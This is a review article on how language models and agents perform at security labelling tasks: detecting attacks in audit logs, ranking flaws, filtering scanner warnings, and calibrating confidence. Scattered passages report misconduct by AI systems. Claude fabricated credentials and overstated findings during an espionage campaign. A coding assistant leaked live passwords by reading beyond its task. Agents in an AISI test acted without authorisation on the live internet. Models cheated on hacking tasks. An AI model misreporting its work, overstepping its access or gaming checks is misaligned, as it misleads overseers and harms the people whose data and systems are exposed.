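A computer's audit log records what each program does, such as which files it opens and which machines it contacts. After an alert, analysts read the log to decide whether an attack took place and how far it spread. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built AuditBench, a benchmark of 51 such cases. For 25 cases, they staged attacks or ordinary work on their own machines and noted each step. They took the other 26 from a public dataset released by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and matched its official attack timeline to the log lines by hand.

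Some logs were too long for a model to read at once, so the researchers split them into sections, usually of 400 lines. The table shows results on the DARPA cases for two of the four tasks. In the first, the model judged whether a log showed an attack or a false alarm. In the second, it had to find each point where the attacker moved from one machine to another.

| Model | Attack cases flagged | Harmless sections flagged | Moves found | False reports of a move |
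|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 1 of 19 | 3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 5 of 5 | 12 of 145 (8%) | 3 of 19 | 12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5 of 5 | 24 of 145 (17%) | 1 of 19 | 15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 of 5 | 115 of 145 (79%) | 7 of 19 | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 5 | 116 of 145 (80%) | 6 of 19 | 33 |

The first column looks perfect partly because of the scoring. A model gets credit for an attack case if it flags any section of the log, even one that has nothing to do with the attack, but in a harmless case every flagged section counts as a separate false positive. A typical attack case has about five sections, so a program that flagged 80% of sections at random would catch it more than 99.9% of the time (1 − 0.2^5). Gemini 2.5 Pro's five out of five is therefore no evidence that it can recognise an attack. A program that flagged 8% at random would catch a typical case only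 about 35% of the time, which makes GPT-5's result more impressive, although five cases are very few.

The error rate in the second task also depends on the denominator. Gemini 2.5 Pro made 33 false reports in 61,121 log lines, a false positive rate of about 0.05%. But it found only six real moves, so about 85% of its reports were wrong. GPT-5 made only three false reports but missed 18 of the 19 moves.

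Models did best at spotting data theft. GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro all found both thefts in the DARPA cases, but Gemini made 22 false reports while the other two made none. On the researchers' own machines, GPT-5 mini found only three of five thefts.

Even GPT-5's 8% false-alarm rate would be a heavy burden if an agent read logs continuously. In the five harmless DARPA cases taken from random moments, one minute of activity on one computer filled about 17 sections, so that rate would produce more than one false alarm per computer per minute. The rate on ordinary logs may be lower, because AuditBench is meant for analysts examining a short stretch of log after an alert, and an existing attack detector had already wrongly flagged the other five harmless DARPA cases.

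Anand and colleagues read the models' explanations for the 19 false alarms that at least four of the five models shared. In 18 of the 19, the models relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. GPT-5 mini treated a script called `login_keys_64bit.bat` as a strong sign of password or keystroke theft. Gemini 2.5 Pro called a scheduled task named `clear_logs` "the most damning evidence". This supports the conjecture that names influence labels, although a model's explanation may not reflect what drove its answer.

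Four of the 19 might not be clear errors. The dataset's creators had labelled all the activity in them harmless, but it included actions such as switching off a system integrity check, which some security teams would want to investigate.

Better instructions helped with most tasks. When the researchers described the attacker's behaviour more precisely and ruled out common sources of false alarms, models made fewer false reports and often found just as many attacks. The effect varied, though, and when judging alerts, Llama 4 did better with the new instructions while Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse. The researchers also tried counting activity that a model rated as "medium" suspicion as well as "high". For most models this added false alarms and found few further attacks, so low ratings generally did not explain the missed attacks.

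### Severity ratings

An organisation can't fix every known software flaw at once, so analysts rank them. In *Prompting the Priorities*, Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rank 384 real flaws using a published scheme with four outcomes: fix the flaw on the normal schedule ("Track"), do the same but watch it more closely ("Track*"), fix it sooner ("Attend"), or fix it as soon as possible ("Act").

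The models answered four questions: whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they could automate an attack, how much control the flaw gives them, and how much harm it could do to the organisation's work and to people. A fixed decision tree then turned the answers into an outcome. The ground truth for the first three questions came from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. The answer to the fourth depends on the organisation, so the researchers invented three organisations: a national power company, a supermarket chain and a small town's leisure centre. With 12 styles of instruction and three repeats, each model produced 41,472 results.

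| Model | Right | Too high | Too low | Unknown or error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 | 53.5% | 18.6% | 12.3% | 15.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.6% | 43.4% | 4.5% | 24.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 21.5% | 28.7% | 2.4% | 47.4% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 18.7% | 64.1% | 2.0% | 15.2% |

Every model rated flaws too high more often than too low. Claude 3 Haiku's answers led to "Act" in 62% of cases, and the figure was almost the same for the power company and the leisure centre. According to the ground truth, no flaw at the leisure centre called for "Act".

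Some of this imbalance follows from the data. In 79% of cases the correct outcome was "Track", the lowest level, so a model could not underrate the flaw. It is fairer to count each error only in the cases where it was possible. Underrating was possible in 8,532 of the results. Claude 3 Haiku underrated 9% of these, DeepSeek-R1 12%, GPT-4o mini 22% and Gemini 60%. Gemini overrated only 19% of the cases that it could have overrated. Gemini, the most accurate model, therefore tended to underrate flaws above the lowest level, which is not visible in the raw counts.

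All four models also did worse than always answering "Track", which would have been right 79% of the time.

The models were cheap even in 2025 and are now well out of date. The instructions encouraged them to answer "unknown" when they lacked information, which is probably why DeepSeek-R1 gave no usable rating in almost half of the cases. Those answers would have wasted an analyst's time without misleading anyone.

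### Real flaws thrown out with false alarms

A code scanner searches source code for patterns that often indicate a flaw, without running the code. Scanners raise many false alarms. Red Hat (2026), which has built an AI system to filter them out, says they make up more than 80% of warnings in some cases. Because such a filter removes warnings, its most dangerous error is to dismiss a real flaw.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5 and DeepSeek Chat as filters. Each model ran in three agent systems (Aider, OpenHands and SWE-agent) and also answered in a single step without one. The main test set was the OWASP Benchmark, a collection of 2,740 small Java programs. Its creators planted a flaw in 1,415 of them and wrote the other 1,325 to look suspicious but be harmless.

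Four scanners together flagged 98.3% of the harmless programs. The best filter, Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent, cut this to 6.3%. The same model without an agent system cut it to 23.0%.

The agent did better because it could follow the code where the scanners could not. One program stores a user's text in a table under one label and a fixed, safe word under another, then retrieves the safe word and uses it in a system command. Two of the scanners reported a flaw because user input had entered the table and something from the table reached the command. In another program, a dangerous step appears to depend on a condition, but the condition compares 7 × 18 + 106 with 200, so its result is always the same. SWE-agent did the calculation and dismissed the alarm. In about half of the cases where it succeeded and the model alone had failed, it had also opened files other than the one with the warning.

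Xiong and Zhang then gave the same agent the programs with real flaws. It completed 1,411 of them and dismissed 314 real flaws (22%) as false alarms. The rate depended almost entirely on the type of flaw.

| Type of flaw | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|
| Attacker's text runs as part of a web page | 0.4% |
| Attacker's text runs as a database command | 1.1% |
| Attacker's text runs as a system command | 2.4% |
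| Browser cookie lacks a security setting | 50.0% |
| Weak encryption | 77.2% |
| Weak hashing (scrambling data with an outdated method) | 84.5% |

For the first three types, the agent can trace a path through the code from the attacker's input to the damage. Weak encryption code runs as its author intended and is a flaw only because experts no longer consider the method safe. The agent sometimes treated warnings about weak encryption as advice on good practice, and sometimes assumed protections that did not exist. Similarly, with sensitive files, models recognise a password more easily than a setting whose importance depends on how a machine uses it.

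Many of the false alarms that the agent failed to remove were also about encryption, so it was not simply too lenient in that category. In these programs, it often noticed a different weakness, such as error details visible to users, and wrongly took it as confirmation of the encryption warning.

If a scanner produced 1,000 warnings, 800 of them false, and the agent performed as it did on the benchmark, a person would have about 206 warnings to read instead of 1,000, and about three-quarters of those would be real. But the agent would also dismiss about 44 of the 200 real flaws, along with about 750 false warnings. The result for a particular company would depend on which types of flaw its code contains.

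The OWASP programs are artificial, so Xiong and Zhang also tested the filters on 50 warnings from real Java projects. Nineteen of the 50 were real flaws. One of the researchers labelled 48 of the warnings by hand. Some runs did not finish, so the totals below vary.

| Model and agent system | False alarms removed | Real flaws dismissed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, OpenHands | 28 of 30 | 12 of 18 |
| GPT-5, SWE-agent | 25 of 28 | 9 of 19 |
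| Claude Sonnet 4, Aider | 23 of 30 | 4 of 19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, OpenHands | 21 of 31 | 2 of 19 |
| DeepSeek Chat, OpenHands | 12 of 31 | 0 of 19 |

GPT-5 removed the most false alarms largely because it dismissed most warnings, whether correct or not. A company that compared only the first column would choose GPT-5, even though it dismissed two-thirds of the real flaws. The samples are too small to rank the models with confidence, but the difference between 12 of 18 and none of 19 is unlikely to be chance.

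A third test gave much better results. To rule out that a model had seen the answers in training, the researchers took 50 warnings from five C or C++ projects with flaws that developers fixed in early 2026. Claude Sonnet 4 in SWE-agent removed 21 of 22 false alarms and dismissed only one of 28 real findings. Without an agent system, it removed eight of the 22. It did no better when the researchers gave it all the files that the agent had opened, so the benefit came from searching and reasoning in steps, not just from having more text.

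Dismissed flaws may still be a problem. More than half of the false alarms in this set were warnings about unused variables, which an agent can settle by searching the code for a use of the variable. The weaknesses listed for the set's 11 types of warning did not include weak encryption or weak hashing, the types with the worst results in the first test.

In one variation, the researchers stopped the agent from opening other files, and its accuracy fell from 96% to 44%. Encouragingly, it answered "unknown" instead of guessing in all 26 cases that it had previously got right and now did not, so an agent will sometimes report that it lacks evidence if it has a way to do so.

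### Whether errors lean towards alarm or silence

Models seem to overstate danger in the log and severity tests, and they dismiss too many real flaws in the filtering tests. This is not simply a difference between models, because some made both kinds of error. In Dobrovolskyi's document tests, GPT-5 labelled about half of the synthetic safe documents as something worse. In AuditBench it flagged 8% of harmless log sections, and as a filter for real Java warnings it dismissed between about half and two-thirds of the real flaws. Claude Sonnet 4 also flagged many safe documents but dismissed more than a fifth of the flaws in the OWASP programs.

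The question the model has to answer may explain part of this. AuditBench asks it to look for attacks, so anything unusual is a candidate. A model used as a filter has to verify a warning that may well be false, so it may look for reasons to dismiss it. This explanation is plausible but untested, since the experiments also differ in their data and their definition of an error. A direct test would give a model the same set of warnings twice, asking it once to find the real flaws and once to find the false alarms.

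There is better evidence that the surrounding software matters. On the OWASP programs, Xiong and Zhang found 145 harmless programs that DeepSeek Chat cleared by itself but called vulnerable when it ran in SWE-agent. With more steps available, it drifted from checking the warning to looking for any weakness. On the real Java warnings, DeepSeek dismissed 11 of 19 real flaws by itself and none in OpenHands. In both tests, running in an agent system made DeepSeek more likely to report a vulnerability. Claude Sonnet 4 showed the opposite effect in the OWASP test, where an agent system removed false alarms that the model had kept by itself.

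It is unclear whether newer models have changed the balance, because the most recent model tested in these five experiments is GPT-5, from August 2025. Larger models were not consistently better in AuditBench, where GPT-5 mini matched GPT-5 on alerts from the DARPA cases and Gemini 2.5 Pro raised as many false alarms as the smaller Flash. Tests of newer models on other tasks give only hints. In tests by Liu and colleagues, GPT-5.5 made few errors about facts visible in the record of an agent's work, so it would probably invent less evidence than the models here. But about a third of Gemini 3.8 Flash's flags were wrong when Xu and colleagues asked it to find personal information, so a recent model can still flag too much.

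False alarms are also easier to notice than wrongly dismissed warnings, because the person who investigates a false alarm finds out that it was false. A wrongly dismissed warning usually disappears from the list, and nobody learns of the mistake unless an attacker finds the flaw or someone rechecks a sample of what the agent dismissed. Security staff who judge an agent by the errors they see will therefore tend to think that it raises too many false alarms, even if it also dismisses real attacks.

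## Reports from real operations and surveys of security staff

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an agent that misreported its findings while spies used it to break into real networks. Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. The group used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, against about 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

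### False claims in an espionage campaign

According to Anthropic, Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". It claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work, and it presented publicly available information as critical discoveries. The first error is factual, and the spies could detect it by trying to log in. The second may have been a false positive, in which Claude quoted real information correctly but wrongly classed it as important.

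Claude also sorted stolen data. In Anthropic's outline of one database theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and finished by grouping the data "by sensitivity and utility" and writing a summary. A person then spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take. That is long enough to reject a worthless item near the top of a list, but probably not to find a valuable record that Claude had wrongly placed near the bottom.

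Anthropic does not state how many credentials Claude reported, how many of them failed, or how much data Claude put in the wrong group, so "frequently" could mean one claim in three or one in twenty. It is also unclear how the false credential claims arose. Anthropic says Claude tested stolen credentials against the victims' systems, which should have exposed any that did not work, but Claude may have reported some before testing them or misread the results. Anthropic suggests that other companies' models probably behave in the same way, but it can only see how people use Claude.

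Outside researchers doubted other parts of the account. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, asked why attackers should get what they want from these models 90% of the time when everyone else gets flattery, refusals and "acid trips". Kevin Beaumont, an independent researcher, said the attackers were not inventing anything new. Ars Technica also pointed out that few of the attacks succeeded and asked whether more traditional methods would have worked better.

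These critics question how much Claude did by itself and how much it helped. None of them disputes that it made false claims, and Tentler's remark suggests that he has had similar trouble. But Anthropic's report contains no logs, so outsiders cannot use it to check Claude's autonomy or its errors.

### Attacks with a checkable goal

Anthropic concluded that hallucination "remains an obstacle to fully autonomous cyberattacks". Later tests suggest that hallucination is now a much smaller obstacle, at least when a program can check whether an attack has worked.

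The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models by having them attack simulated company networks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete AISI's test attack on a small, weakly defended network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, covers a much harder network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 that it completed, and an infrastructure fault cut short the twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed in every run.

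The models worked without human help, so any false claims they made did not stop them. A success rate does not measure how many false claims they made. The test's design suggests why such claims might matter less there than they did to GTG-1002.

The models had to recover one password hash, a scrambled form of an administrator's password that can itself serve as a login credential. A run counted only if the model supplied the correct hash, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, a Romanian news report. An invented hash would have earned nothing. Many of the steps towards a goal like this give clear feedback, because a login succeeds or fails and a program runs or crashes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI observed the models forming hypotheses and designing experiments to test them. An agent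 that tests its beliefs this way loses time when one is false, but it can recover. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so the model had plenty of time to make mistakes and recover from them.

Suppose an agent reports 20 passwords, each with a 20% chance of working. A program can try them all in seconds, and if the chances are independent, there is a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) that at least one works. The 16 or so false claims hardly hinder the attacker. False claims also did not prevent success in the hacking puzzles that Seah and colleagues describe, where nearly half of the successful runs contained a hallucination.

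This only works when wrong guesses have few consequences. On a real network, repeated failed logins can lock an account or alert the defenders. Zero Energy had automated defences but no security team, so nobody was there to respond to a wrong guess. The models' safeguards were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. AISI still considers the result "a floor, not a ceiling" for what the models can do, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

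A passed check also shows only that the answer is right, not how the model reached it. Kouremetis (2026) found in *Every Model Cheats* that 37.1% of passes on a set of hacking tasks involved cheating, such as looking up a published solution. The Zero Energy models had no internet access, so they could not have looked up solutions online.

The testing company Irregular asked GPT-6 Astra to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, and it solved none in the top tier. These scores do not separate failures caused by hallucination from those caused by a lack of skill.

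Anthropic's statement therefore no longer holds for an attack with a fixed, checkable goal inside an unmonitored network. It may still hold for other parts of an espionage campaign, such as deciding which stolen records matter, where a wrong label produces no error message.

Defenders often have no quick way to check whether a reported flaw is real. David Lindner, the head of information security at Contrast Security, told SC Media that attackers "don't care about false positives" as long as they find enough real flaws. If a scanner reports 20 flaws and four are real, an attacker can stop at the first one that works, but a company has to investigate all 20 to find the four.

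Some defenders now also ask models to prove that the bugs they report are real. *30 days with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), by the security company Tenable, describes using advanced models on the company's own code and getting reproducible attacks that proved the bugs were real. A working attack is strong evidence of a flaw, but failure to produce one is much weaker evidence that the code is safe, because the model may have missed a way to attack it.

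### Fifty reported vulnerabilities in curl

Some of the most useful evidence on false reports comes from curl, an open-source program for transferring data that runs in phones, cars and televisions. Its maintainers have published their verdicts and have no AI scanner to sell. In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code for them and reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, curl's founder, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the security team spent several hours on the list and agreed with only one item, which it rated low severity.

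In November, curl received 45 more claimed vulnerabilities from OSS-Scanner, an Anthropic service that scans important open-source projects. Stenberg describes the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

| Maintainers' verdict | May (Mythos) | November (OSS-Scanner) |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | 1 | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 1 | 36 |
| False alarm | 3 | 4 |
| Total reported as vulnerabilities | 5 | 45 |

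Only 11% of the November findings were vulnerabilities, but 91% identified a real problem in the code. The usual error was to misclassify a real defect, not to report one that didn't exist. Stenberg considers the reports high quality but "way too eager to call them vulnerabilities". Even the three false alarms in May described real behaviour, which curl's documentation already mentioned as a limitation.

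In one of the November findings, the scanner had the issue backwards, and its proposed change would have created the vulnerability it reported. An agent with permission to apply its own fixes could have made curl less safe.

The verdicts depend partly on what the maintainers count as a vulnerability. They had recently begun to treat some very unlikely problems as ordinary bugs instead of low-severity vulnerabilities, so they might have confirmed more of the 45 a year earlier. This change is unlikely to explain the whole result, because about 43% of vulnerability reports to curl earlier in 2026 turned out to be ordinary bugs, compared with 80% of those from OSS-Scanner.

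The Mythos scan in May found one vulnerability in curl and probably missed many others. In late May, Stenberg expected curl to reach 30 published vulnerabilities for the year before the end of June. By November, the maintainers had confirmed 81. Some of the 50 or so beyond the expected 30 may be in code written after the scan, but curl is a large program that is nearly 30 years old, so many were probably there already.

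### Repeated scans of the same code

A scanner's findings can also change from one run to the next. Contrast Security's *The Hidden Cost of AI Security Scanners* reports a test on a 50,000-line Java program. The company sells a competing approach that monitors programs while they run, and it uses one of the test's results in its sales material.

A simple scanner using Claude Sonnet 4.6 returned 45, 47 and 47 findings in three runs. Contrast counted about 35 unique findings among them, presumably after merging similar ones. Only six appeared in all three runs, which is where Contrast's 17% figure comes from. A scanner using a more expensive Claude Opus model repeated seven of about 28 findings, or 25%.

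The 17% figure counts only findings that appeared in all three scans, so the overlap between two scans was higher. Contrast also reports that 49% of the findings appeared in just one scan, which leaves about 12 that appeared in two. These numbers imply that a typical scan contained about 20 of the 35 findings, and that about half of those would appear again in another scan. This is still poor, because a company that scanned once would have seen little more than half of what three scans found.

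Inconsistency alone does not show which findings were wrong, since a finding that appears only once may be real. Contrast also compared three scanners on the same program. Two of them reported the two clearest real flaws, but the simple one reported neither. Contrast's staff checked every finding that the scanners rated high or critical, but report only that "a meaningful portion" were false.

They do explain one false alarm, from a larger program. The code built a database query by inserting text into it, a technique that can let an attacker rewrite the query. Here the text was a fixed value in the program, so no attacker could change it, but the scanner still rated the code a critical flaw. As with the malicious packages and the logs, the model apparently reacted to a suspicious pattern without establishing what it did in context.

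The scan of that larger program, which has 1.8 million lines, cost $315 and returned 3,560 findings. Contrast estimates that checking them would cost about $128,000, assuming each takes half an hour of an engineer's time. Contrast also tried using AI to filter findings. Claude reviewed 523 of its own findings, confirmed 1.1% and could not decide on 73%. A panel of three models from different companies confirmed 14.9% and sent 57% for further analysis, but Contrast's engineers found that half of the findings left after filtering were false.

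Other vendors report smaller variation, although they measured different things. In Tenable's *AI code security with Claude Mythos Preview*, the number and severity of findings varied by up to 30% between runs. Snyk's VulnBench JS 1.0 test measured how closely each model's results matched those of Snyk's own scanner. The overall score of the least consistent Claude configuration varied by 3.5 percentage points. An overall score can stay almost constant while the individual findings change, just as Contrast's simple scanner returned nearly the same number each time. Tenable and Snyk both sell security tools and present conventional scanners, which return the same results on every run, as the more consistent option.

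### Severity grades in real cloud accounts

The largest of these field studies, *Contextualization of Third-Party Cloud Security Findings* (Goldberg and Engelberg, 2026), tested an agent that changes the severity grades assigned by other tools. Those tools are cloud security platforms, which check a customer's systems against a list of rules and grade each violation according to the rule it breaks. The grade is therefore the same whether the affected machine faces the internet or sits unused. The agent investigates each violation's surroundings and then re-grades it. Both researchers work for Sola Security, whose technology the agent uses.

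In the main example, a platform gives a "high" grade to a set of firewall rules that accepts traffic from any address. The agent finds that the rules protect only internal load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers. An attacker on the internet cannot reach these load balancers, so the agent lowers the grade to "medium".

The researchers ran the agent on 9,967 high-severity findings from two commercial platforms in eight working environments. It changed 75.1% of the grades, lowering 58.5% and raising 16.6%. Nobody established the correct grades, so the 75.1% is not an error rate for the platforms.

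For many of the changes, the researchers used a program to read the deciding fact, such as whether the load balancers were still internal, directly from the cloud provider. The agent was right in 99.4% of the cases this check could settle. Counting every finding the program could not check as an error would lower the figure to 81.8%. All 24 known errors concerned only three cloud resources.

So the agent rarely invented or misread the fact it relied on, but it could still give a wrong grade by overlooking another fact. For example, the load balancers may be internal while an attacker has another route to the same servers. Goldberg and Engelberg did not measure how often the agent overlooked such facts, or test whether it would give the same grades if run again. The live checks also covered findings from only one of the two platforms.

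Missed facts matter most when the agent lowers a grade. Its rules let it lower a grade after finding one protective feature but require more evidence to raise one. That reduces unnecessary alarms but makes it easier to play down a serious problem. If 1% of the roughly 5,830 lowered grades were wrong, about 58 serious problems would have moved down the queue. The study has no data on later attacks, as Help Net Security's *Most high-severity cloud security findings are downgraded* notes, so it cannot show whether attackers exploited any wrongly downgraded problems. Laboratory results give some reason for concern. In one test published by AWS, changing the instructions cut GPT-5.4's false positive rate from 81.0% to 10.1% but raised its false negative rate from 1.5% to 33.6%.

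### A survey of security testers

In 2026, Pentest-Tools, which sells software for finding security flaws, surveyed security practitioners about AI. Among respondents who had produced findings with AI, nine in ten reported that people had to do substantial checking by hand, according to ITPro's *I bought the tool to save time*. Slightly more than 60% put the share of findings that needed such checking at between 5% and 25%, and 27% put it at more than a quarter.

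These answers do not give an error rate, because a careful tester has to validate real flaws as well as false ones. The most common answer also implies that at least three-quarters of findings did not need significant validation, which is less alarming than the headline figure. ITPro does not report how many people responded or how Pentest-Tools chose them, so readers cannot judge how well they represent the profession. Pentest-Tools sells testing tools, so it benefits if customers worry about the accuracy of AI findings.

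The comments are more informative about the kinds of error. One respondent received 300 findings from an AI tool and spent two days sorting them. About 250 were "junk", which included duplicates, suspected flaws that nobody could exploit, and CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of known flaws) that did not exist. Only the invented CVEs are clearly hallucinations, and a program could catch them by looking up each number in the catalogue. Deciding whether a real weakness is exploitable takes longer, because someone has to understand the system around it.

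The survey also asked whether teams could cope with 500 or more possible flaws from a single job. One in five respondents had a process for this, 39% said it would strain their team, and 30% called it unmanageable. A team that can't keep up will probably leave some findings unchecked, so a large number of false alarms can cause it to miss real flaws that the AI has reported.

### Secrets exposed without an attacker

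Agents have also exposed secrets during ordinary work. *I leaked secrets* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review. It read all of the computer's environment variables, stored settings that often include passwords, and leaked live passwords. The assistant had also repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. An agent in Jha and colleagues' experiment did something very similar when it lacked permission to read a file.

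The assistant clearly read far more than it needed, and it admitted the leak afterwards. Its admission does not show that it had mislabelled anything, because it may have recognised the passwords and exposed them anyway, as the refund agent did with the customer's risk flags.

A useful test is whether the harm would still have happened if the agent had labelled everything correctly. An agent that prints every setting on a computer exposes the passwords whether or not it recognises them as passwords, so the main problem is excessive access. If an agent has to read `config.yaml` before publishing a folder and mistakes a live password in it for a dummy, the problem is mislabelling. Tighter permissions would prevent much of the harm in the first case but little in the second, unless they also stopped the agent from publishing without approval.

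Lists of incidents often combine the two. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security products, including one for controlling agents. The total covers damage to working systems in general, so it cannot be used as a count of leaked secrets, let alone wrong labels.

One serious incident happened during a test, so the number of runs is known. In July 2026, agents in an AISI evaluation took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the live internet. AISI's *Incident Report* records this in 10 of 122 runs, about 8%. The figure measures how often agents exceeded their task when they had internet access and some safety filters were off, not how often they misread what they found.

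### Missing totals and unnoticed errors

Cyera's 188 cases cannot be converted into an error rate, because nobody has published how many comparable tasks agents completed. The cases would be about 0.02% of a million tasks, or 0.00002% of a billion. The count is also probably too low, since it includes only cases where someone noticed the damage and disclosed it.

An organisation that logs every action its agents take still needs ground truth to judge whether their findings are correct. At Contrast's estimate of half an hour per finding, an engineer would need almost 5,000 hours, or well over two years of full-time work, to check all the findings in the Sola study. Some of the answers would remain debatable, as curl's changing threshold for what counts as a vulnerability shows.

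Checking a random sample takes much less work. If reviewers examined 300 randomly chosen findings that an agent had downgraded and found no mistakes, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its downgrades were wrong, because with an error rate of 1%, a sample that size would contain no mistakes only about 5% of the time (0.99^300). The sample has to come from the items that the agent downgraded or cleared. Sola's researchers checked the facts behind such decisions but not the decisions themselves. Contrast calls the flaws that scanners miss "harder to measure" and gives no rate for them.

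## Experiments on checking a label before the agent acts on it

A wrong label does no damage until someone or something acts on it. An organisation can therefore accept that its agent will make mistakes and put a check between the label and the action. How strict the check should be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### When a label is good enough to act on

An agent should act on a label only when acting has a lower expected loss than holding back. *UtilityBench* (2026), a test of how models make decisions when some errors are worse than others, credits the general approach to a 2001 paper by Elkan.

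Suppose that publishing a secret costs 500 times as much as withholding a harmless file. If *p* is the chance that a file is harmless, publishing it has an expected loss of 500(1 − *p*) and withholding it has an expected loss of *p*. Publishing is the better choice when

500(1 − p) < p, which means p > 500/501, or about 99.8%

The agent should therefore publish a file only if the chance that it contains a secret is below about one in 500. For any other cost ratio λ, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). The organisation has to choose the ratio, and would presumably choose a much higher one for customer passwords than for an office rota.

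The same "harmless" label can meet this standard in one folder and fail it in another. The agent in the earlier base-rate calculation finds 90% of sensitive files and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of the files are sensitive, 99.9% of those it labels harmless really are harmless, so it may publish them. If 10% are sensitive, the figure falls to 98.8%, and the agent should withhold every file unless it can tell which of its labels are more reliable.

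The agent could also ask a person for a review. Suppose a review always gives the right answer and is a tenth as bad as withholding a harmless file. The agent should then publish without asking only if *p* is above 99.98%, withhold without asking only if *p* is below 10%, and ask otherwise. When such a review is available, the agent needs to be more certain before it publishes without asking.

### Calibrated confidence

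To apply the rule to individual files, the agent needs a calibrated probability for each one. Calibrated means that about 99.8% of the files it rates as 99.8% likely to be harmless are harmless. If only 98% are, the agent publishes ten times as many secrets as the rule assumes.

Models' stated confidence is often informative but too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on general questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88% and their accuracy averaged 79%. They were overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. In the hardest version of one task, which was to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their confidence was 34.2% and their accuracy was 9.6%. Across all versions of that task, the models that reason before answering were well calibrated, with an average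 confidence of 53.5% and an accuracy of 54.2%.

Agents did worse when they had to judge a whole job. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 programming tasks. Another copy of the same model then inspected each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success | Ability to separate successes from failures |
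|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column gives the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Most of Gemini's estimates were close to 100%, but only about 20% of those attempts succeeded. A rule requiring 99.8% confidence could have let many of the failures through.

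Asking the second copy to look for bugs reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. In one task, a plausible one-line fix failed. An ordinary reviewer had given it an 85% chance of success, while a reviewer told to look for bugs noticed that a later step would still leave out the missing data and gave it 25%. For GPT-5.2 Codex, however, the new instructions lowered the estimates for good and bad solutions by about the same amount, so the estimates became more realistic but did not distinguish good solutions from bad ones any better.

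An organisation can get that kind of improvement by recalibrating, which means replacing each stated confidence with the past success rate of similar statements. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that an agent's confidence can help rank its decisions but should not be read as a probability without this step. Recalibration does not help if the model gives right and wrong labels the same confidence. A threshold as high as 99.8% is also hard to verify, because reviewers would have to check about 1,500 files above it and find no secrets, by the same calculation as for the sample of downgraded findings.

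Training can also make an agent's confidence more accurate. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded a small agent for matching its confidence to its results. The agent became better at predicting which tasks it would fail, but not at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. A labelling agent with the same limitation might learn which files are difficult but not when it has misread one.

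A model may not act on its stated confidence, even when that confidence is useful. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a penalty of 0.1 to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models rarely abstained, even at the highest penalties. The researchers then used ordinary code to decide whether to answer or abstain, based on the penalty and the model's stated confidence. On a set of very hard questions with penalties of 10 points or more, this raised the scores of all ten models in the published results, but all ten still scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question.

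Some models respond more to the stakes. The four that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, but not often enough. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that Gemma 27B abstained more often when its confidence was low or the stated threshold was high, but gave its own confidence only about two-thirds of the weight it should have.

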